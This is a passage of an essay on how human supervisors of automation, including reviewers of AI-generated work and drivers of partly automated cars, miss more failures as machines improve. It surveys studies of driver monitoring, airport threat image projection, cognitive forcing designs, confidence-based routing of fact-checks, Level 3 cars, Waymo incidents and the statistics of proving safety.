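This is the closest thing to a record of how approval changes as programmers gain experience with AI, and it seems to show growing complacency. But the reviewers had also become much busier over the same period, and the AI models had improved. They may have approved more code without comment because they trusted it, because they had no time, or because there was less to criticise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare reviewers whose workload stayed the same while the AI improved.

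The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging, which suggests that uncaught errors per pull request did not rise. If so, the code may have improved enough to offset weaker human review, or the automated reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer caught. But a company reverses only the changes whose faults someone has noticed, and some faults take longer to appear than this study lasted. A flat rate also means more reversals in total, because the number of merged changes per engineer had doubled.

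Studies of other projects differ on how much review AI-generated code receives. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who examined 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These findings can both be true if reviewers ignore some AI changes and examine others closely. A project-wide average miss rate would not distinguish code that a reviewer read carelessly from code that nobody opened.

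### An experiment that could settle it

A researcher on the grading experiment told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". A direct test would give each group of reviewers the same AI-written answers with known mistakes, mixed with a different number of correct answers. One group would see a mistake in one of every 5 answers, and the others in one of every 20, 100 or 500.

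Every group has to review the same AI mistakes, because the errors left in an improved system may be harder to spot. Everyone should also read the same description of the AI, which would remove Collins's objection, and learn its accuracy from a long practice session. Evans and colleagues' mammogram study came close to this design, but the setting changed along with the base rate.

The experimenters would need to record correct AI answers that reviewers overturned as well as the errors they missed. They would also need a group that did the same work without AI, to show whether an AI with a human reviewer does worse than a person working alone. They should report results for the first AI error each reviewer encounters separately from results for later ones, since catching the first may make people more careful with the rest.

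Cost is probably the main reason nobody has measured how often reviewers miss errors when the error rate is very low. To measure a miss rate of about 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points, researchers need reviewers to see roughly 320 errors. At one error in 500 answers, that takes 160,000 reviews, or a little over eight hours' work from each of 320 people at a minute per answer. A company that already employs reviewers could do it more cheaply by adding known errors to their normal work and removing them before the output reaches anyone else.

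The results would show the rising side of a peak if, for example, reviewers missed 10 per cent of errors when one output in 20 was wrong but more than 50 per cent when one in 100 was wrong, because a larger share of all outputs would then be uncaught errors.

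## Designs that try to keep the supervisor attentive

Manufacturers and employers can try to keep supervisors from missing more failures as a machine improves. They can monitor the supervisors, stage extra failures, give them back some of the work, or require them to answer before they see the machine's answer. Each approach has had some success in experiments, but most of those experiments used machines that failed many times an hour. The same approaches may not work when a machine fails once a year.

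### Driver monitoring

Steering-torque systems, such as the one in the Teslas Mueller studied, cannot measure where the driver is looking, and they often fail to detect a hand that is resting still on the wheel. Koopman notes that drivers have also defeated torque sensors with everyday objects and devices made for the purpose.

A camera films the driver's face, and software estimates where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them. This is closer to measuring attention, but drivers have blocked the camera's view with sunglasses or held a phone above the steering wheel so that they seem to be watching the road. The two BlueCruise crashes suggest that a phone near the wheel or a very brief glance at the road can defeat such a system.

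Warnings usually escalate if the driver ignores them, but Koopman thinks the car should also drive more cautiously as soon as it detects inattention, and stop somewhere safe if the driver still does not respond. After every crash, he would ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk.

Studies of ordinary driving do not show whether stricter monitoring makes drivers more attentive. The Tesla study did not compare stricter warnings with milder ones, and in the Volvo study the drivers who had the most insistent warnings were also recruited and trained differently from the others.

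### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested reminders under more controlled conditions. On a test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly while following another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or a balloon shaped like a car. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact.

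| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief: supervise the car | Two-page manual on the car's limits | Half-hour class with videos of risky situations |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
| Car's response to the obstacle | Braked by itself | None | None |
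| Drivers who crashed | Not tested | 5 | 16 |

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched live video of the driver's face and triggered a warning when the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or looked mostly away for 12 seconds. No driver then looked away for more than eight seconds. The fuller instructions may also have helped, and a camera system would probably detect inattention less well than a person does.

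Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. A reminder to hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers who received it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were reminded only to watch the road. Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and several had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

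Victor and colleagues emphasise that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. This is clearest in the second experiment, where all five drivers who crashed watched the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third, 38 per cent of those who crashed looked away during that time, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash, so a stricter reminder might have prevented a few of these crashes. Even with the 3.4-second limit, a car at 120 km/h travels 113 metres before the first warning.

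The crash rate could be quite different on a real road, because a backup safety driver sat in the car and hitting a rubbish bag on a test track does little harm. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had deliberately done nothing. Three seconds is barely more than the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review. No group drove past the obstacle by hand, so the study does not establish how many drivers would have hit it without automation.

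The study still shows that monitoring is not enough. It can make drivers look at the road, but they must also understand that the car is not going to act. Reminders respond to where drivers look, so they may keep drivers' eyes on the road even as failures become rarer. But each uneventful hour probably strengthens drivers' expectation that the car will cope, and reminders about eyes or hands don't correct that expectation.

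### Fake bombs in real suitcases

Airport security has tried to keep screeners attentive by making threats appear on their screens more often. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture; otherwise, staff search the bag.

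Donald Broadbent discussed the idea in 1964, before airport screening existed, for radar operators and industrial inspectors, according to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*. The idea has a sound basis in the prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that this effect arises partly because people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

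In principle, this is the remedy best suited to a very reliable machine. Suppose an employer adds s fake errors to every 1,000 documents that an AI system writes, and reviewers cannot tell them from the f real ones. The reviewers will then behave as if the failure rate were f + s, and uncaught failures become

R = f × m(f + s)

Once real errors are much rarer than fakes, the miss rate stays close to m(s), and R falls in proportion to f. On the steep curve used earlier, m = 1/(1+f²), if an AI system makes one error per 1,000 documents, its reviewer misses 0.5 errors per 1,000 documents on average. Adding ten fakes per 1,000 documents lowers that to 0.008. R still peaks as f varies, but at 0.025 instead of 0.5.

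All this assumes that fakes look like real failures. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for fakes projected onto loose items in trays and 8 per cent for those projected onto bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

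Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared screeners' scores on fakes with their ability to find real objects. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million fakes, which the software added to 2.9 per cent of images. They also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on the fakes had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

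The screeners found 79 per cent of the real items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the fakes. An airport that saw a score of 90 per cent on fakes and assumed screeners did as well on real items would expect them to miss ten in every 100. Judging by the covert tests, they would miss about 21. Scores on fakes also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. A screener with an average workload would have seen about 2,760 fakes in that time. These came from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures every year.

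Neither study tested whether adding fakes makes screeners better at finding real weapons. That would require comparing covert-test results at checkpoints with and without fakes. The best evidence that the method works comes from Becker's and Wolfe's laboratory experiments with added targets. An insertion rate of 2.9 per cent may be too low for the full benefit, since laboratory volunteers missed many targets that were about as rare.

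Fake threats do not prevent screeners from tiring. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners. When they were busy, their detection of fakes began to fall after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. The European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time.

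The feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues mention a risk that screeners who only ever see fake threats will assume a bag is safe once the feedback shows that the software added nothing to the image. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

### When staged failures destroy trust

People often proposed adding artificial signals to keep watchers alert, but Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

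Her objection does not apply to a fake gun in a suitcase, because the gun imitates a threat from a passenger and gives the screener no reason to doubt the X-ray machine. A fake error in an AI system's work, however, looks like the system's own mistake.

If an AI system gets one answer in 100 wrong and an employer secretly corrupts four more, the system will seem to reviewers to make five times as many errors as it does. They may overturn more of its right answers, or ignore it and do the work themselves, as Ephrath's operators did. The employer can avoid much of this by revealing each fake as soon as the reviewer has decided, including the ones the reviewer missed. Reviewers then learn the system's true error rate but still cannot tell in advance whether the next error is real.

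Revealed fakes can also correct misplaced trust, because they let supervisors estimate what share of failures they catch, which they normally can't do. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 fakes and finds 40 real errors, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which ten got through. This estimate works only if the fakes are as hard to spot as the real errors. The airport records suggest that fakes tend to be easier to spot, in which case the estimate will overstate the share of real errors the reviewer catches.

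The employer also has to write believable errors to plant in the work, pay reviewers to read them, and remove every one before the work is used. If a fake dosage stays in a patient's record, the employer has caused that error.

Bainbridge's objection is much harder to answer for a car in traffic. A car that deliberately steered towards a barrier to test its driver would be dangerous, and one that only simulated the failure would have to tell the driver afterwards that it was a test. Many drivers would presumably switch the feature off. Staged driving failures therefore belong in simulators and on test tracks.

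### Handing some of the work back

Another remedy is to have the person occasionally do the machine's task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any engine problem it missed. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. Others did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and the rest never did.

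In one experiment, all the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then controlled the task manually for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than those who had not. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it does not show whether the benefit would last longer. Participants may have monitored better because they had practised the task, because the change relieved the monotony, or because they had been reminded that engine problems occur.

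In 1983, Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Some operators apparently wanted more than that. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

During manual control, the person does the task less well than the machine would, and this drawback matters more as the machine improves. Suppose drivers make 0.3 dangerous errors per 1,000 miles when driving by hand, and that doing so for a tenth of the distance cuts the share of the machine's errors they miss while supervising from 50 to 30 per cent.

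| Car's failures per 1,000 miles | Harmful errors with no manual driving | Harmful errors with 10% manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.033 |

The practice prevents two in five errors with the least reliable car, but it increases errors more than sixfold with the most reliable one, because nearly all of them happen during the practice. Above some level of reliability, returning work to the person on the job therefore causes more errors than it prevents, even if it keeps improving supervision.

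Simulator practice avoids this drawback, and Bainbridge recommended it for plants whose managers would reject hands-on control in every shift. She thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but only a realistic one could teach fast, accurate reactions.

### Training with real failures

Supervisors can also practise on a machine that fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the software gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were told only that it might make mistakes. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

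Training with failures reduced complacency but did not remove it. People who had experienced failures during training checked significantly more, but still not enough to verify the diagnosis fully. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

The result fits the modest effect of Victor's classroom training. The trained drivers watched a video of a car failing to detect an obstacle and were told that they would have to brake or steer, but 16 of the 60 still crashed. But experiencing a failure may not be enough if the next one is of a different kind. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared, and five of the 16 drivers still hit the bag.

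Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. This limitation grows as a machine improves, since engineers tend to fix the failures they know about first. The effect of training also has to last through long periods when the machine performs well. Bahner and colleagues tested people soon after training, so their experiment provides little evidence about a supervisor who last saw a failure two years ago.

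Warnings are much easier to give than training. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people working on medical decisions the same information about an AI system's mistakes, presented as either its accuracy or its risk of error. They report that emphasising the risk of error reduced the influence of the system's biases on people's decisions. A warning that one answer in four is wrong gives people an obvious reason to check, but a truthful warning that one in 10,000 is wrong may discourage them from checking.

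### Answering before the machine does

Software can also make people think before they see or accept its advice. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause serves the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time.

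Participants had to pick the right ingredient to remove. In one forcing design, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
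| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think cut the share who followed wrong advice by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

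Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing designs also led people to reject some good advice. The averages suggest that when the AI's advice was correct, people were right about 72 per cent of the time if they saw it at once, and about 67 per cent with a forcing design. If those rates stayed the same as the AI improved, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because the difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, but it shows that a design that helps with a mediocre AI might make decisions worse with an excellent one.

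People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust least the designs that protected them best. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong. An employer would also have to pay for the extra thinking time. People who must answer before seeing the AI's answer do the whole job by hand, which removes much of the reason for having the AI.

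Answering first at least keeps the person in practice, even if the AI rarely fails. But people who learn that the AI will nearly always correct their mistakes may stop trying on their first answer. Buçinca's participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, too few to reveal such a change.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing designs can make automation bias worse.

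*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether people think harder when they see only part of an explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they were least likely to accept them with a full explanation.

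This seems to contradict Buçinca's results, where people who were shown a full explanation straight away followed wrong advice most often. The reason may be that some explanations are easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Anyone can add up the distances along a suggested path. But when Buçinca's AI failed to recognise the starchiest food on the plate, its explanation left that food out, so people could find the mistake only by examining the meal themselves.

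## Designs that stop relying on constant supervision

Designers can also change the supervisor's job so that safety no longer depends on someone watching all the time. The machine might alert a person when it needs help, stop automatically, refer only uncertain cases to a person, or do the whole job alone. Most of these designs assume that the machine can detect situations it can't handle.

### Machines that call for help

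A Level 3 car drives itself and asks the driver to take over when it cannot cope. If it detects a share c of its own failures early enough to give a useful warning, uncaught failures are

R = f × [c × mₐ + (1 − c) × mₛ]

Here mₐ is the share of failures the driver misses after an alarm, and mₛ is the share the driver misses when the car stays silent.

Suppose the driver is watching a film, as Level 3 permits, and misses only 2 per cent of failures that trigger an alarm but all of the silent ones. This table shows the results for 1,000 failures.

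| Share the car detects | Missed after an alarm | Missed in silence | Total uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| 95% | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| 99% | 20 | 10 | 30 |

When the car detects 90 per cent of its failures, the undetected 10 per cent account for 85 per cent of those that get through. A better alarm that halved the misses after a warning would stop nine more failures per 1,000 from getting through, while a car that detected half of the currently undetected failures would stop 49 more. Undetected failures make up most of those that get through until the car detects about 98 per cent of all failures.

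Whether the Level 3 car is safer than one whose driver must watch constantly depends on how well people watch. It has to detect about 97 per cent of its own failures to do better than a watching driver who misses 5 per cent, but only 71 per cent to do better than one who misses 30 per cent.

An alarm that comes too late to help counts as a silent failure. Tesla's Full Self-Driving gave such warnings in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Developers also struggle to measure c, because the car's log lists every alarm but omits failures the car never detected.

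Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". People's performance often declines gradually under strain, which engineers of her time considered an advantage over machines. She thought designers should not copy this trait because gradual failures are harder for a human monitor to notice.

### Level 3 cars on the road

BMW and Mercedes-Benz both sold Level 3 systems that worked only in easy conditions. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, drivers in Germany could watch a film or read a book at up to 60 km/h in the BMW and 95 km/h in the Mercedes. In the United States, Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada. According to ArenaEV, the system also needed daylight, clear weather, a speed below 40 mph and a car ahead to follow.

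Drive Pilot gave drivers 10 seconds to resume control, EVMagz reports, the time earlier reviewers judged adequate for a distracted driver. The car has to keep driving safely during those 10 seconds or detect the problem 10 seconds in advance. In that time it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Safe Self Drive's *Mercedes Level 3 Drive Pilot review*, a less established source, says the car stopped with its hazard lights flashing if the driver did not respond.

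A Level 3 car must stay under control if a part fails before the driver's attention is back on the road. It therefore needs duplicate brakes, steering, power supply and control units, as well as extra sensors, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). BMW charged about €6,000 for the system, and its development chief, Joachim Post, said too few customers bought it. S&P Global (2026) also blames low demand on limited usefulness and regular deactivation.

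BMW dropped the option from its 2026 7 Series, and Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. Both now emphasise Level 2 systems that do more of the driving. BMW's lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of its Level 3 system. Buyers get automation that works on far more of their journeys, but they are no longer allowed to look away from the road. If the lumberjack effect applies to drivers, this change makes them worse at recovering when the automation fails.

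The companies withdrew Level 3 for commercial reasons, so their decision is not evidence that drivers ignored requests to take over. A clean crash record in slow traffic and good weather also would not show that people can take over safely at motorway speeds. That ability may be tested soon. General Motors plans to sell a system in 2028 that lets drivers look away, and AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* quotes an analyst who expects several companies to offer one at highway speeds around then. Mercedes may go further, as Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that its technology chief told reporters it would focus on Level 4 instead. WardsAuto had earlier reported that Mercedes was also developing a faster Level 3 system.

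### Machines that stop by themselves

Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A plant that automatically stops a pump when a pressure reading is abnormal loses some production if the alarm is false, but it doesn't need an operator to watch closely all night.

Other processes can't be stopped easily. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be kept stable, so a person or a machine must keep controlling it. Bainbridge thought operators could sometimes "buy time" with responses they had practised until they were automatic. If an emergency needed more actions than a person could perform in time, the machine would have to do some of them. Failures too fast even for this shared response needed a reliable automatic one. If that wasn't possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that the plant should not be built.

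A car is harder to stop safely than a pump but easier than an aircraft. It can stop within seconds, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. The two Fords on BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. A stopped car can also block traffic, and many cars may stop at once if they share the same software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions driverless taxis that shut down in San Francisco during a power outage.

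False alarms make this worse. Suppose a car would crash once per million miles, and a detector prevents that crash but triggers 200 needless stops over the same distance. If one in 100 stops in a live lane leads to a collision, the detector causes two crashes for each one it prevents. If the car can reach the hard shoulder, and only one in 2,000 stops there leads to a collision, the detector prevents ten crashes for each one it causes.

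A vehicle therefore has to keep driving until it can stop safely. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company, planned for its trucks to pull off the road if they could and slow gradually to a halt if they couldn't, according to Transport Topics' *Defining Driver Responsibility When Trucks Begin to Drive Themselves*. The truck needs working steering and brakes to do either, even if the original fault was in one of them.

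### Letting the machine decide the cases it is sure of

A reviewer of AI output rarely has to act as fast as a driver on a motorway, because most documents can wait. An employer can let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this approach on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026).

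Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The language model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of statements rated at 70 per cent were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's estimate every time. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI alone. They were right 62 per cent of the time when the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, but they would have done better to accept its answer when it put the probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent.

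People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave even odds. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this apparent complacency did little harm. The main problem was that people trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

The second stage compared several ways of dividing the work.

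| Who decides | Person sees the AI's estimate | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person, every statement | No | 68.9% |
| Person, every statement | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI, every statement | n/a | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise person | No | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise person | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked best. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases left to them made no significant difference, which makes sense because an estimate near 50 per cent gives them little information. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says that radiologists in another experiment became less accurate when they saw an uncertain AI estimate.

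This design avoids the prevalence effect because reviewers see only close cases. As the AI improves, they receive fewer cases, but each still has a roughly even chance of being false. The work also becomes harder on average. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and reviewers who never see an ordinary case may forget what one looks like.

The AI's confident mistakes now reach the public with no human check, like a car's silent failures. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how involving people would affect the accuracy of a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. The model alone was right about 86.4 per cent of the time. Sending the most doubtful 13.9 per cent of statements to people would raise this by about 0.4 percentage points, while having people decide every statement with the model's help would lower it to 83.0 per cent.

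If people get two-thirds of the doubtful statements right, these figures imply that Sol is wrong on about one in ten of the statements it decides alone. The true share is probably lower, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

The Sol figures are predictions, since nobody in the experiment used that model. They depend on the assumption that a person who sees an estimate of 60 per cent works equally hard whether the AI is usually sure or usually unsure. People who learn over months that an AI is excellent may put in less effort. This is less likely if they see only doubtful cases, which is another reason to divide the work instead of asking them to review everything.

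### Removing the driver altogether

Many truck developers decided not to work on the problem of handing control back to a person. When Transport Topics interviewed them after the Tempe crash in 2018, several companies, including Waymo, were working directly on Level 4. Kartik Tiwari, co-founder of Starsky Robotics, considered it futile and unsafe to build trucks that might hand back control unexpectedly. Richard Beyer of Bendix, which makes truck brakes, called Level 3 "not super practical". He preferred a system that puts the truck in a safe condition before giving the driver control.

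The developers had commercial reasons as well as safety ones. A manager at Bosch said haulage companies would not pay for automation just to make drivers more comfortable, and that training drivers not to trust a Level 2 system too much would probably cost more than it was worth. The developers still depended on supervisors during testing. Starsky's trucks signalled for a driver in the cab to take over, and Beyer said that Level 4 prototypes were "really Level 2" because bad weather could blind their sensors.

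When nobody supervises the car, every failure goes uncaught. Every improvement to the car then makes it safer, so harm can't peak at intermediate reliability. But when the company removes the supervisor, harm immediately rises from f × m (the failure rate times the supervisor's miss rate) to f. If a safety driver was catching nine failures in ten, harm rises tenfold.

Waymo now provides more than half a million driverless trips a week (Walford, 2026, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*). Its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road.

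A falling crash rate can hide a serious weakness in one situation. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended motorway rides, recalled 3,871 driving systems and resumed the rides in late July with new software. On 5 November, three more cars drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. California then barred driverless Waymos from all its motorways, and Waymo paused motorway rides in its other markets.

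Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the recent construction-zone incidents, so they would not raise its crash rate. But they show why an automatic stop cannot replace a supervisor in every case. Waymo told NHTSA that in May its cars had either not recognised the roadworks or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. If a car doesn't detect a problem, it won't stop for it. A person might have seen the problem easily. One passenger told CBS News that during a ride in May he had noticed construction signs, lights and police while the car sped up.

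Several Waymo cars made the same mistake on the same day, which is a particular risk when a whole fleet runs the same software. The incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also drive into roadworks. Waymo told CBS News it would continue testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Proving that nobody needs to watch

A company that wants to remove the supervisor has to show that f itself is low enough. The simplest evidence is a long record without failures. If a car fails at a rate of r per mile, independently from mile to mile, its chance of driving n miles without failing is

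(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a car fails r times per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show at that confidence that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, a company needs 300 million miles without a death. If one person dies, it needs about 474 million.

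In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles by itself between 2009 and 2015, less than half of 1 per cent of that distance. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

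The distance also grows as the car improves, because demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles. The most reliable cars are therefore the hardest to prove safe as well as to supervise.

Companies usually have to collect these miles under supervision, because an unproven car driving alone could kill people. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always tested with trained operators ready to take over, and that California and some other states required it. But a supervised record measures f × m. If operators catch 90 per cent of potentially fatal failures, 300 million supervised miles without a death support only the claim that the car itself has fewer than 10 such failures per 100 million miles.

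Developers can correct for this by replaying each takeover in a simulator, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. Each software update also weakens the evidence, because the miles were driven with an older version.

The company could get a result sooner by counting less serious crashes. Human drivers in the United States had about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would show a lower rate. The company would then have to assume that a car with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones. That assumption could be wrong for a car that almost never bumps another vehicle but fails to recognise a rare kind of danger.

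An employer who wants to stop reviewing an AI system's work faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If reviewers check 3,000 outputs and find no serious errors, the rule of three suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 outputs contains one. But if reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the same result suggests only that the rate is below one in 500.
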